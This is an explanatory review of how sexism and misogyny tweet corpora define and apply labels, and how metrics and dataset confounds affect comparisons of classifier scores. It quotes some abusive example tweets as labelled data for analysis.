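# Label schemes in sexism and misogyny corpora, and how to compare results across them

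## What the labels mean and how scores are calculated

Researchers in natural language processing, the computer analysis of human language, build programs that detect posts, mostly tweets, expressing prejudice against women or hatred of them. Moderators use these programs to find posts for review, and social scientists use them to measure how common such posts are. The programs, called classifiers, learn to assign labels such as "sexist" or "not misogynous" from a corpus, which is a collection of posts that people have already labeled. A classifier's score measures how well its labels match the human ones on posts it was not trained on.

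The following two scores use different labels and metrics, although they may look comparable. Jha and Mamidi (2017), in *When does a Compliment become Sexist?*, sorted tweets under three labels: "hostile" for openly negative sexism, "benevolent" for sexism in a positive tone, often a compliment, and "others" for tweets that are not sexist. Their best classifier reached an F1 of 0.87 (87.22% in the abstract). A year later, ten teams competed to separate misogynous English tweets from the rest at Automatic Misogyny Identification (AMI), part of the evaluation campaign EVALITA 2018. AMI was a shared task, a public competition in which teams build systems for the same corpus and metric. The highest English accuracy in the *Overview of the Evalita 2018 Task on Automatic Misogyny Identification (AMI)* (2018) is 0.704, achieved by the system described in *Hateminers* (2018).

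Jha and Mamidi used a different label scheme (the list of labels, the definition of each, and the rules for combining them) from AMI, so comparing their scores doesn't show that misogyny is harder to detect than sexism, or that the AMI winners built the worse classifier. Jha and Mamidi's program chose among three labels and the AMI systems between two. The annotators (the people who assign the labels) worked from different definitions, and the tweets came from different searches. "Others" covers so much of Jha and Mamidi's corpus that a program giving that answer every time would score 0.71.

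### From posts to labels

Work on a corpus should start with a definition. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) puts this step before data collection because the definition determines which posts are worth collecting.

Researchers then collect posts, but a random sample is of little use because it would contain very little sexism. Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *SemEval-2023 Task 10*, cite an estimate that all abuse may make up as little as 0.1% or 1% of posts, and sexism is only part of that. So researchers search where they expect to find it. The AMI organisers searched for slurs, monitored the accounts of likely victims, and downloaded the past tweets of users who declared their hatred of women in their profiles. Jha and Mamidi searched for phrases such as "smart for a girl", and they concede that their search terms biased the result and probably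 missed many forms of benevolent sexism. Kirk and colleagues tried to reduce this bias by combining six sampling methods on two platforms, Reddit and Gab.

Cleaning can greatly shrink a corpus. Jha and Mamidi identified 7,205 benevolent tweets, but only 712 remained after they removed retweets.

*Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022) adopts a distinction between two ways of instructing annotators. In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply written criteria and set aside their own opinions. In descriptive annotation, researchers want those opinions and treat disagreement as part of the result. Most corpora are used to train classifiers that give a single answer, so they need consistent labels and therefore prescriptive annotation. Khurana and colleagues find, however, that many corpora use definitions loose enough for annotators to fall back on personal judgement.

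Kirk and colleagues chose the prescriptive approach. They recruited 19 women as annotators, each of whom had passed a test of 200 posts, and gave every post to three of them. If the three did not all agree on "sexist" or "not sexist", an expert decided. Other projects settle disagreement by counting votes. In EXIST, a series of shared tasks on sexism in English and Spanish, the organisers accept a yes-or-no label for a tweet only if more than three annotators chose it, and they leave posts without such a majority out of the standard evaluation. Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of EXIST 2025*, also keep the votes as a "soft label", so that researchers can test how well a classifier predicts the division among annotators. These rules affect the difficulty of the test, because removing the posts that split the annotators leaves an easier set than sending them to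 an expert.

Last, the researchers split the corpus. Kirk and colleagues put 70% of their 20,000 posts into a training set, 10% into a development set for tuning, and 20% into a test set. The published scores come from the test set.

### Four kinds of label set

The label set is the list of labels an annotator may choose from, and its structure decides which metrics make sense.

A *binary* set has two labels, and every post gets one of them. AMI's first subtask is binary: misogynous or not misogynous.

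In a *multi-class* set, each post gets exactly one of three or more labels. Jha and Mamidi, whose set is multi-class, give "Women are like flowers who need to be cherished" as an example of benevolent sexism. A tweet with that label cannot also be labelled hostile.

In a *multi-label* dataset, a post can have several labels. Plaza and colleagues list five types of sexism, including "objectification" and "stereotyping and dominance". A post that rates women's bodies and says women belong in the kitchen could receive both labels, so the percentages for the five types can add up to more than 100.

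A *hierarchical* set has levels, and the label chosen at one level limits the choices at the next. Kirk and colleagues first ask whether a post is sexist, then assign sexist posts to one of four categories, and then to one of 11 finer types. Their version of the sentence about flowers is labelled sexist, then "animosity", then "backhanded gendered compliments". Jha and Mamidi's "benevolent" label overlaps with this last one, but it is one level below "sexist" rather than two.

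A label set can be of more than one kind. The EXIST set is hierarchical, since only sexist posts receive a type, and its lower level is multi-label, since a post can have several types.

### Sexism, misogyny and hate speech

Labels with similar names can stand for different concepts. Dutta, Banducci and Camargo (2024), in *Divided by discipline?*, reviewed 48 studies that measure sexism or misogyny online and found no consensus across disciplines on what either word means. Some researchers treat the words as synonyms. Others define misogyny as a part of sexism or an intense form of it, and many use the words interchangeably even after acknowledging a difference.

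The dictionary sense of sexism is the broadest. Jha and Mamidi quote the Oxford dictionary, which defines it as "prejudice, stereotyping, or discrimination, typically against women, on the basis of sex". This definition doesn't require hostility, and "typically" allows for men as targets. The argument for such a broad definition is that it includes sexist compliments. Telling a woman that she is clever for a girl involves no insult, but the remark rests on a low opinion of girls. Jha and Mamidi also cite work by Dardenne and colleagues (2007) in which benevolent sexism harmed women's cognitive performance more than hostile sexism did.

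Corpora do not all use "sexism" in its dictionary sense. Kirk and colleagues count only explicit or implicit abuse directed at women because of their gender. Plaza and colleagues define sexism much as the dictionary does, but their "sexist" label also covers tweets that report or condemn sexist behaviour. Their positive class, the posts a detector should find, therefore includes a woman's account of a stranger putting his hand on her leg in the subway.

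Most of the computing literature uses "misogyny" to mean hatred of women, largely for practical reasons. If misogyny is a form of hate, then detecting it is a special case of hate speech detection, and researchers can use existing methods and corpora. *Misogyny Detection in Twitter* (Pamungkas, Basile and Patti, 2020) takes this approach and, like the AMI organisers, uses the wording "hate or prejudice against women". Prejudice against women is also the dictionary definition of sexism, so an annotator who took the phrase literally could label mild stereotypes as misogynous.

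On a third view, misogyny is one part of sexism. Kirk and colleagues reserve "misogyny" for expressions of hate and chose "sexism" for their corpus because subtler prejudice can also do substantial harm. The EXIST organisers likewise describe sexism as ranging from explicit misogyny to implicit behaviour, and list "misogyny and non-sexual violence" as one of its five types. This view makes corpora easiest to compare, since every misogynous post would also be sexist.

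The philosopher Kate Manne argues that sexism and misogyny differ in function, not in severity. In passages from her book *Down Girl* (2018), which the website A Working Library reproduces in *Lab coats and witch hunts*, sexism is the "justificatory" branch of a patriarchal order, a society in which men dominate, and misogyny is its "law enforcement" branch. Sexism supplies the theory, for instance that women are naturally worse at mathematics, while misogyny threatens and punishes women who step out of their assigned place. Manne explained to Cleary (2018), in the interview *It Takes Many Kinds to Dismantle a Patriarchal Village*, how one can occur without the other. A sexist may sincerely believe in natural differences and be open to correction. A misogynist may hold no such belief, and may be content to see women in powerful posts as long as they defer to the men in charge. Manne adds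 that in practice the same person is often both.

Manne argues against defining misogyny as hatred of women partly because hatred is hard to prove. As Kathryn Norlock explains in the American Philosophical Association's *APA Newsletter on Feminism and Philosophy* (2019), if misogyny is a feeling, nobody can be certain that a person has it unless that person confesses. Even then, people can object that a killer loved his mother or also killed a man, so he cannot have hated all women. Manne therefore focuses on the hostility that women face for breaking patriarchal norms, whatever the perpetrator feels.

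One objection, from a critical essay in Boston Review, is that Manne tells readers how they ought to think about misogyny more than how they do think about it. That description is fair, but Norlock counts the same feature as a merit, and anyone who writes annotation guidelines also prescribes how to use a word. A harder problem for corpora is that an annotator usually sees a single post, while the post's social function depends on who is under attack and for what. One of the AMI organisers' examples of misogyny reads "Women are inferior to men..so shut up please!" On Manne's account, the first half is sexism and the second half is misogyny, but the AMI labels do not separate them. If Manne is right, the rule that every misogynous post is also sexist is false.

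Hate speech is a separate category because it also covers targets other than women. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) collects competing definitions, many of which list gender alongside race, religion and sexual orientation. Khurana and colleagues define hate speech by a negative reference tied to membership of a group. Under their definition, "They should lock you up!" is a threat but not hate speech, even if the person addressed belongs to a minority. It becomes hate speech if the writer adds a slur for that minority. Similarly, the AMI organisers label a tweet that says all girls turn out to be bitches as misogynous, but not one that calls @chiellini a bitch.

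Khurana and colleagues recommend that any definition of hate speech specify five things: the target groups, their social status, the speaker, the type of negative reference, and the possible consequences. The social status criterion determines whether attacks on men count, and the type of negative reference determines whether a compliment can. Benevolent sexism usually falls outside hate speech because most definitions require abuse or attack, so a corpus of hate speech against women is likely to contain few examples of it.

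### The metrics

Suppose that annotators have labelled 100 posts and that a classifier has labelled the same posts. The counts are invented.

| | Classifier: sexist | Classifier: not sexist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators: sexist | 18 (true positives, TP) | 12 (false negatives, FN) | 30 |
| Annotators: not sexist | 6 (false positives, FP) | 64 (true negatives, TN) | 70 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

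*Accuracy* is the share of all posts that the classifier gets right:

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) = 82 / 100 = 0.82

*Precision* is the share of the posts flagged as sexist that really are, according to the annotators. *Recall* is the share of the sexist posts that the classifier finds:

precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 18 / 24 = 0.75

recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 18 / 30 = 0.60

*F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of them:

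F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.67

For example, one of Jha and Mamidi's weaker classifiers, a support vector machine, had a precision of 0.89 on hostile tweets but a recall of 0.33, so it missed two thirds of them. Its F1 was 0.48, whereas the ordinary average of precision and recall would be 0.61.

*Macro-F1* is the F1 of each class, averaged over the k classes, so that small classes count as much as large ones:

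macro-F1 = (F1 of class 1 + … + F1 of class k) / k

In the table, the F1 for "not sexist" is 0.88, and macro-F1 is (0.67 + 0.88) / 2 = 0.77. A paper that reports "F1" for a binary task may mean 0.67 or 0.77, a difference larger than many reported improvements. Kirk and colleagues rank systems by macro-F1. Plaza and colleagues give the F1 of the positive class for yes-or-no tasks and macro-F1 for the others. They also warn that F1 penalises confusing two types of sexism as heavily as confusing sexist with not sexist, so their official metric is the Information Contrast Measure, which takes the hierarchy into account.

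Jha and Mamidi's 0.87 comes from a single calculation over all three labels together, unlike the versions of F1 above. Precision, recall and F1 all equal 0.87 because every post gets exactly one label. Each mistake is then a false positive for the label the classifier chose and a false negative for the correct one, so the two totals are equal and all three metrics reduce to the share of posts labelled correctly. The 0.87 is therefore an accuracy, and in that respect it matches the AMI figure. Macro-F1 could be much lower. For the support vector machine, the three class scores of 0.80, 0.48 and 0.89 average 0.72. Jha and Mamidi give no class scores for their best classifier, so readers cannot calculate its macro-F1 from the paper.

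*Kappa* measures something else, namely how far annotators agree with each other beyond what chance would give:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a second annotator replaces the classifier in the table, the observed agreement is 0.82. The first annotator labels 30% of posts sexist and the second labels 24%, so they would agree by chance on 0.30 × 0.24 + 0.70 × 0.76 = 0.604 of posts. Kappa is (0.82 − 0.604) / (1 − 0.604) = 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

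This version, Cohen's kappa, works for two annotators. Fleiss' kappa extends it to three or more. Observed agreement is the share of pairs of annotators who agree, averaged over all posts. If two of three annotators agree on a post, one pair in three agrees. Chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each label's share. Jha and Mamidi report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.74. The AMI organisers report agreement of 0.81 on whether an English tweet is misogynous and 0.45 on the type of misogyny, but they do not name the coefficient, so it is unclear whether their 0.81 is better than Jha and Mamidi's 0.74.

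### The order of steps

A researcher who wants to compare results from two corpora should start with the checks that take the least work. These cover the number of posts, the class share of each label (the percentage of the corpus that carries it), and the exact metric, recalculated where the paper gives enough information. The researcher should then read the definitions alongside labelled posts and the agreement figures, because annotators do not always apply a definition as intended. A label mapping is worth writing only after these steps. It is a stated rule for converting one corpus's labels into another's, for example "hostile" and "benevolent" both into "sexist". The cross-corpus test, in which a classifier is trained on one corpus and tested on another, should come last because it takes the most work and its result is hard to interpret without the earlier steps. A poor score may come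 from a real difference between sexism and misogyny, but it may equally come from a bad mapping, careless labels or a different metric.

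## Racism, sexism, hostile and benevolent: two linked tweet corpora

About 93% of the unique tweets in Jha and Mamidi's corpus come from an older one. Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, had collected those tweets to study hate speech, with racism as much in mind as sexism, and had labelled them "racist", "sexist" or "neither". Anyone who wants to know what Jha and Mamidi mean by "hostile" therefore has to start with what Waseem and Hovy meant by "sexist". (Zeerak Waseem now publishes as Zeerak Talat, but the corpora still go by the older name.)

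### Racist, sexist or neither

Waseem and Hovy retrieved 136,052 tweets over two months and labelled 16,914 of them, without explaining how they chose which ones. They gave each tweet exactly one of three labels:

- "sexist": 3,383 tweets (20.0%) from 613 accounts
- "racist": 1,972 tweets (11.7%) from 9 accounts
- "neither": 11,559 tweets (68.3%) from 614 accounts

Waseem and Hovy did not balance the classes, because they wanted the corpus to be as realistic as possible. But because of how they searched for tweets, nearly a third of the corpus is racist or sexist, far more than in a random sample of tweets.

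They began by searching manually for common slurs against religious, sexual, gender and ethnic minorities. In the results they noted terms that recurred in hateful tweets and a few accounts that posted many such tweets. They then collected the corpus through Twitter's search interface, using 17 terms. Some concern race or religion ("islam terrorism", "asian drive", "race card") and others concern feminism and its opponents ("feminazi", "WomenAgainstFeminism", "notallmen"). Another is "MKR", short for *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking show whose viewers often tweeted abuse at the female contestants.

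An advantage of this method is that the same searches also return harmless tweets. "Muslims" is one of the most frequent words in the racist tweets, but it also occurs in a tweet arguing that banning Muslims from entering a country solves nothing. Training on both kinds of tweet may make a classifier less likely to rely on the word alone.

### Eleven criteria for "offensive"

Waseem and Hovy labelled the tweets themselves, using a written list. An outside annotator, a student of gender studies, then reviewed their labels and disagreed with them mostly about sexism. By their list, a tweet counts as offensive when it

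1. contains a slur about sex or race;
2. attacks a minority;
3. tries to silence a minority;
4. criticises a minority without a well-founded argument;
5. promotes hate speech or violent crime without directly using it;
6. criticises a minority by way of a straw man;
7. blatantly misrepresents the truth, or tries to distort views on a minority with unfounded claims;
8. supports a problematic hashtag, such as #BanIslam;
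9. stereotypes a minority negatively;
10. defends xenophobia or sexism; or
11. contains an offensive screen name, is ambiguous at best, and is on a topic that meets one of the other criteria.

Waseem and Hovy's list determines whether a tweet is offensive but has no rule for classifying an offensive tweet as racist or sexist, so they must have gone by the target. That is easy when the target is obvious, but they don't say which label takes precedence when a tweet attacks, say, Muslim women.

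The list also fits racism better than sexism. Waseem and Hovy derived part of it from an essay on race by Peggy McIntosh, negating the privileges she described white people as having, and added the rest from common sense. Six of the eleven criteria are about "a minority". Women are not a minority in number, so these six apply to sexism only if "minority" means a group with less power. Waseem and Hovy presumably meant this, but another annotator using the same list could read the word differently.

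Two of the criteria cause problems. Waseem and Hovy define a problematic hashtag as one that meets another criterion on the list, and they concede that such hashtags are hard to identify. The screen-name criterion allows a label to depend on a username rather than the message. Jha and Mamidi later deleted usernames before training their classifiers, which would have removed the evidence for any such label.

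The ninth criterion matters most for a comparison with Jha and Mamidi because it covers only negative stereotypes, and no other criterion on the list describes flattering ones. A tweet praising women as natural mothers would probably have been labelled "neither".

### How accounts and topics shaped the classes

Only nine accounts wrote the tweets labelled "racist", and *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) found that one of them, "Vile Islam", wrote 99% of those tweets. Two other accounts, "Yes You're Sexist" and "Male Tears #4648", posted more than 70% of the sexist tweets. Judging only by their names, these two accounts may have reposted other people's sexism to mock it. If so, much of the "sexist" class reflects which tweets the account holders chose to mock, more than their own opinions.

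With so few accounts, a classifier can do well by recognising authors. In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (2019), Arango, Pérez and Poblete imagine a program that labels every tweet from the account with the largest number of sexist tweets "sexist", every tweet from the account with the largest number of racist tweets "racist", and all other tweets "neither". They calculate that it would reach an F1 of 87%.

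Arango and colleagues also re-examined two published classifiers that had scored 93% and 94% on this corpus. In both studies, information about the test tweets had leaked into training. In one, the researchers computed word features from all the labelled tweets, including the test set. In the other, they duplicated each hateful tweet before splitting the corpus, so copies of the same tweet ended up in both the training and test sets. After Arango and colleagues corrected these errors, macro-F1 fell from 93% to 73% for one classifier and from 95% to 80% for the other.

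Arango and colleagues then split the corpus so that no account had tweets in both the training and test sets. Macro-F1 dropped to 44% and 35%, although these figures are for two labels, hateful or not, instead of three. The test was severe because they kept at least 85% of each class for training, which forced the most prolific accounts into the training set. The classifiers therefore learned mainly from a handful of authors and had to detect hate in everyone else's tweets.

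Topic is a separate problem, because it would remain even if every tweet had a different author. Waseem and Hovy noticed part of it themselves. They report a "sampling effect", since many sexist tweets came from viewers of *My Kitchen Rules*, and many racist ones were about Islam or Judaism. Their own classifier, a logistic regression on sequences of up to four characters, reached an F1 of 73.9%. One of the twenty sequences that counted most towards "sexist" was "kat", the name of a contestant on the show. (Their precision of 72.9% and recall of 77.8% would give an F1 of 75.2%, so the 73.9% is presumably an average over classes or test rounds. They do not say which.)

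Wiegand and colleagues merged "racist" and "sexist" into one abusive class and listed the words most strongly associated with it. The top four were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer". None of the 17 search terms relates to football, so the tweets containing these words may well have entered the corpus through the prolific accounts. To test how such words affect a classifier, they trained one on the corpus and ran it on 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of the tweets as abusive, but when the researchers read them, they found that at most 5% were abusive.

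Wiegand and colleagues also measured how much their classifier's score depends on a few words. With all words, it had a macro-F1 of 80.5% on the corpus. It scored 76.3% without the 17 search terms and 74.7% without 25 topic words that have no evident connection to abuse. The losses are moderate, so the classifier was using other information too. But the researchers picked the 25 words from a list of only 100, and they expect the corpus to contain more words of this kind.

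The criteria define "sexist" fairly broadly, but the tweets with that label cover a much narrower range. Almost all the sexist examples a classifier would be trained on are complaints about women who comment on football, tell jokes or cook on television. The "racist" tweets are narrower still, since nearly all of them come from one account and express hostility to Islam.

### The follow-up corpus with a "both" label

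Later in 2016 Waseem published another corpus, in *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, to find out whether annotators' knowledge of hate speech affects their labels. Feminist and anti-racist activists (the experts) and paid crowdworkers (the amateurs) both labelled its 6,909 tweets, so the class shares depend on which group's labels a researcher uses.

Waseem added "both" to the label set, which covers the tweet about Muslim women. The set is still multi-class, with one label per tweet, so a researcher who wants all the sexist tweets has to combine those labelled "sexism" with those labelled "both".

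The two corpora share 2,876 tweets, so merging them without removing the duplicates may put the same tweet in both the training set and the test set.

### Ambivalent sexism theory

Jha and Mamidi's labels come from social psychology. In *The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory* (1996), Glick and Fiske distinguished hostile sexism, which is antipathy toward women, from benevolent sexism, which feels positive to the person who holds it. They traced both to paternalism, gender differentiation and heterosexuality, each of which has a hostile and a benevolent form. The descriptions and examples below follow Jha and Mamidi's account of the theory.

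| Component | Hostile form | Benevolent form |
|---|---|---|
| Paternalism | *Dominative*: women are not fully competent adults. Example: women should stay at home. | *Protective*: women are the weaker sex, and men should cherish and protect them. Example: women are like flowers. |
| Gender differentiation | *Competitive*: only men have the ability to govern. Example: women are incompetent at work. | *Complementary*: women have good qualities that men lack. Example: "It's so good that I thought your brother wrote it!" |
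| Heterosexuality | *Hostility*: sexual attraction goes together with a wish to dominate. Example: a sexual insult aimed at Kat. | *Intimacy*: men need the romantic closeness of women. Example: a man is nothing without a woman's love. |

"Ambivalent" refers to the combination of hostile and benevolent sexism. Glick and Fiske found that people who score high on one tend to score high on the other. In *Beyond Prejudice as Simple Antipathy*, Glick, Fiske and colleagues (2000) attribute the hostility to men's dominance over women and the warmer attitudes to men's dependence on them. They argue that the pair exists across cultures.

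Warm attitudes toward women can be called sexist because of their effect. Glick and Fiske (1997) argue in *Hostile and benevolent sexism* that both the hostile and benevolent forms help to justify patriarchy and traditional gender roles. A man who believes that women need protection has a reason to keep them at home, as does a man who thinks they are incompetent.

Glick and Fiske's theory only partly fits tweets. Their inventory measures people's attitudes, and a person can be both hostile and benevolent in their sexism, but Jha and Mamidi give each tweet only one label. In the theory, the positive feeling belongs to the person who holds the attitude, whereas Jha and Mamidi's annotators had to judge tone from the words alone.

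The example about the brother also differs from the theory, in which complementary differentiation credits women with qualities that men lack. The remark instead implies that a woman could not have written anything so good. Its tone is friendly, but its content is close to the belief that women are incompetent at work. The same is true of "smart for a girl", one of Jha and Mamidi's search phrases. They seem to have followed the shorter definition at the start of their paper, which counts any sexist tweet with positive sentiment as benevolent. That definition covers more than Glick and Fiske's three forms of benevolent sexism.

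### How Jha and Mamidi assembled three classes

Jha and Mamidi wanted to study benevolent sexism, which earlier detection work had ignored, and they collected only benevolent tweets.

1. They searched Twitter for phrases such as "like a man", "for a girl" and "love of a woman", and for hashtags such as #womensday and #everydaysexism. This gave them 95,292 tweets.
2. They went through these by hand and kept 7,205 as "benevolent". A tweet qualified if it showed protective paternalism, complementary gender differentiation or heterosexual intimacy.
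3. They took the tweets that Waseem and Hovy had labelled "sexist" and renamed them "hostile". They count 3,378, five fewer than the original paper.
4. They took all 11,559 of Waseem and Hovy's "neither" tweets and renamed them "others".
5. They left out the racist tweets.
6. They removed retweets, which left 712 benevolent, 2,254 hostile and 7,129 other tweets, 10,095 in all.

Three annotators checked the benevolent tweets, but Jha and Mamidi describe no such check of the inherited ones. They reason that sexist tweets in a hate speech corpus will be hostile. This is plausible because Waseem and Hovy's criteria mention only negative stereotypes, but Jha and Mamidi define "hostile" as sexist with an explicitly negative emotion, and nobody had applied that definition to these tweets. When they ran a word-based sentiment analysis on their corpus, it rated 86% of the hostile tweets as negative,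 10% as neutral and 3% as positive. Such tools make many mistakes, so the remaining 14% may include many hostile tweets as well as tweets that belong under another label. Samory, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Call me sexist, but*, later adopted the labels "hostile", "benevolent" and "other" before they had the tweets relabelled.

Leaving out the racist tweets makes "others" narrower than its name suggests. In this scheme "others" means not sexist, and a racist tweet that does not mention women would belong there. The training data contained no such tweets, so the classifiers' scores don't show how they would label one.

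Removing retweets left only a tenth of the benevolent tweets but two thirds of the hostile ones. Jha and Mamidi infer that people retweet benevolent sexism more because it seems harmless, noble or even romantic. This may be true, but the two classes come from searches that different researchers ran for different purposes. A search for a stock phrase about a woman's love will find more copies of one popular tweet than a search for reactions to a cooking show. To test the idea, a researcher would need hostile and benevolent tweets from the same search.

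### Telling the searches apart

The same mismatch affects the classifiers. Every benevolent tweet came from Jha and Mamidi's searches, and every hostile or other tweet from Waseem and Hovy's, so a classifier can identify many benevolent tweets by their search terms without learning anything about sexism.

The word lists in the paper suggest that this would be easy. Eight of the ten most frequent content words in the benevolent tweets occur in the search terms that Jha and Mamidi list: "man", "woman", "like", "love", "good", "girl", #womensday and #adaywithoutwomen. The most frequent three-word sequences include "think like man" and "without love woman". The most frequent sequence in the hostile tweets is "kat and andre", and the ten most frequent words are the same ten that Waseem and Hovy reported for "sexist", in the same order.

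Jha and Mamidi's searches returned about 88,000 tweets that they did not judge benevolent, which would have included harmless uses of "like a man" and #womensday. If they had put some of these in the "others" class, a classifier would have had to separate sexist uses of a phrase from innocent ones, as it must for "muslims" in Waseem and Hovy's corpus. Without them, a classifier trained on this corpus may well label an ordinary Women's Day greeting as benevolent sexism.

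Jha and Mamidi's classifiers detected benevolent sexism better than hostile sexism. Jha and Mamidi argue the opposite, that hostile sexism is easy to identify and benevolent sexism is hard to pinpoint because it looks like a compliment. Their support vector machine, which weighs individual words, found 69% of the benevolent tweets but only 33% of the hostile ones, although it had three times as many hostile tweets to learn from. It was correct for 97% of the tweets it labeled benevolent. The most likely reason for this gap is that the hostile tweets share their search terms with the tweets labeled "others" and the benevolent tweets do not.

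Benevolent sexism may really be more formulaic than hostile sexism, full of proverbs and greeting-card lines that a classifier could easily learn, which would also explain the score. A corpus collected by searching for such phrases cannot show whether this is true. Removing the search phrases and retraining, as Wiegand and colleagues did with Waseem and Hovy's corpus, would at least show how much the score depends on them, but Jha and Mamidi did not try this.

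### What the 87% measures

The 87% that Jha and Mamidi report for fastText is an accuracy, although their abstract calls it an F1. In the body of the paper they call it precision at 1, which is the share of tweets for which fastText's top-ranked label, out of three, is correct. FastText, a classifier from Facebook's research lab, works with single words and short word sequences, so it is well suited to learning search phrases.

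Labeling every tweet "others" would be right for 70.6% of the unique tweets. FastText cuts the errors by a little over half, from 29.4% of tweets to 12.8%. This is a real improvement, but the overall score doesn't show how well fastText identifies benevolent tweets, the class Jha and Mamidi cared about most. These make up only 7.1% of the corpus, so a program could miss all of them and still score as high as 93%. FastText surely found some, given how many the simpler support vector machine found, but confirming this would require scores for each class.

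The 87% may also be slightly too high. Jha and Mamidi trained on 70% of the tweets and tested on the rest. They report 0.81 after 5 passes through the training tweets, 0.84 after 8, and 0.87 after 10 and after 15. They mention no separate development set, so they may have chosen the number of passes using the test results.

Jha and Mamidi give precision, recall and F1 by class for their two other classifiers, which makes a fuller comparison possible. These are the support vector machine and a sequence-to-sequence model, a neural network that reads the words in order. The table below gives accuracies for both, calculated by weighting each class's recall by its share of the unique tweets. The sentiment row is also calculated. It shows the result of labelling every positive tweet "benevolent", every negative one "hostile" and every neutral one "others", assuming that the results of Jha and Mamidi's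 sentiment analysis hold for the unique tweets.

| Program | F1 benevolent | F1 hostile | F1 others | Macro-F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "others" | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Sentiment only | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Support vector machine | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Sequence-to-sequence model | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| FastText | not reported | not reported | not reported | unknown | 0.87 |

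The order of the two middle classifiers depends on the metric. The support vector machine has higher accuracy because it does very well on "others", the largest class. The sequence-to-sequence model has higher macro-F1 because it finds twice as many hostile tweets. The gaps are small, and Jha and Mamidi tested one classifier with ten rounds of cross-validation and the other on a single split, so neither ranking deserves much weight.

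The sentiment row is more surprising, because a rule with no training matches both classifiers on macro-F1 and beats them on hostile tweets. This suggests that the classes differ in tone, as the theory predicts, so the classifiers may have used tone as well as search terms. But the two explanations are hard to separate here, because "love", "good" and "smart" are positive words and Jha and Mamidi searched for all three. The rule is also weakest on benevolent tweets, where tone matters most. About half of the tweets it labels benevolent are actually "others", because many cheerful tweets are not sexist.

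The 87% suggests that fastText can usually identify which of three groups of tweets a new tweet resembles when two of the groups come from one project and the third from another. This corpus cannot show whether fastText could find benevolent sexism in tweets collected some other way.

The table below gives the class shares of Jha and Mamidi's corpus with and without retweets. Removing retweets reduces the benevolent share from a third to 7%, so a study that uses the full version has a very different corpus from the one used for the published scores.

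| Corpus | Year | Language | Source | Labels | Items | Class shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 2016 | English | Twitter: 17 search terms, with most racist and sexist tweets from three accounts | racist, sexist, neither | 16,914 | racist 11.7%, sexist 20.0%, neither 68.3% |
| Waseem's follow-up | 2016 | English | Twitter: 2,876 tweets also in the earlier corpus | racism, sexism, both, neither | 6,909 | differ between expert and amateur labels |
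| Jha and Mamidi, unique tweets | 2017 | English | Twitter: new searches for "benevolent", the rest from Waseem and Hovy | benevolent, hostile, others | 10,095 | benevolent 7.1%, hostile 22.3%, others 70.6% |
| Jha and Mamidi, with retweets | 2017 | English | as above | as above | 22,142 | benevolent 32.5%, hostile 15.3%, others 52.2% |

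## Misogynous: the AMI and HatEval shared tasks

Jha and Mamidi added new labels to existing tweets, whereas the organisers of the AMI shared tasks applied one label scheme to different corpora in English, Spanish and Italian. "Misogynous" has the same definition in each corpus, which should make scores easier to compare, but the best accuracy on English tweets was 0.913 at the AMI task of September 2018 and 0.704 at the one in December 2018.

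### Three layers of labels

Anzovino, Fersini and Rosso (2018) introduced the scheme and a corpus of tweets in *Automatic Identification and Classification of Misogynistic Language on Twitter*, and they supplied the corpus to both 2018 shared tasks. An annotator makes up to three decisions about each tweet.

The annotator first decides whether the tweet is misogynous, meaning that it expresses hate or prejudice against women. If it is, the annotator chooses exactly one of five behaviours. The definitions below paraphrase those in the *Overview of the Evalita 2018 Task on Automatic Misogyny Identification (AMI)*, and the examples come from it too.

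| Behaviour | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotype and objectification | A fixed, oversimplified idea of women, or a description of their bodies, often against a narrow standard | "Women play your role..#gobacktothekitchen" |
| Dominance | A claim that men are superior to women | A tweet calling women inferior and telling them to shut up |
| Derailing | Justifying abuse of women and denying men's responsibility, or turning a conversation towards something more comfortable for men | A tweet arguing that a woman in a tiny skirt is "asking for it" |
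| Sexual harassment and threats of violence | Sexual advances, requests for sexual favours, or threats meant to assert power over women | A threat of rape |
| Discredit | Slurs against women "with no other larger intention" | A string of insults aimed at the actress Asia Argento |

The third decision is about the target. A misogynous tweet is "active" if the writer aims it at a specific person, as in a tweet telling @JulieB that she should die. It is "passive" if it is about women in general or a group of them, as in "Women: just an inferior breed!!!" The labels don't describe how aggressive a tweet is.

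Tweets that are not misogynous get neither a behaviour nor a target, so the scheme allows eleven combinations, ten for misogynous tweets and one for the rest. ODESIA's *Misogynistic behavior and target classification*, a page on a Spanish portal for evaluating language technology, gives the definitions used at the first AMI task. They match those of the second task word for word.

"Discredit" is the leftover category, which an annotator can choose only after ruling out a larger intention. The definitions of derailing and threats also depend on the writer's intention, which is often unclear from one tweet. Pamungkas, Cignarella and colleagues (2018), in *14-ExLab@UniTo for AMI at IberEval2018*, read the labelled tweets and found no clear line between the categories. For instance, "Bad girls get spankings" is labelled "dominance", although it would fit sexual harassment at least as well. They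 also found that abuse full of swear words could count as dominance or discredit, depending on whether the emphasis was on the man or on the woman he was insulting. Because the annotator must pick one behaviour, a tweet that both objectifies and threatens a woman gets only one of those labels.

The scheme has no label for sexist compliments. "Women are like flowers" arguably expresses a fixed and oversimplified idea of women, so it could count as a stereotype, but the organisers' collection methods were unlikely to find many tweets like it.

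### Keywords, victims and declared misogynists

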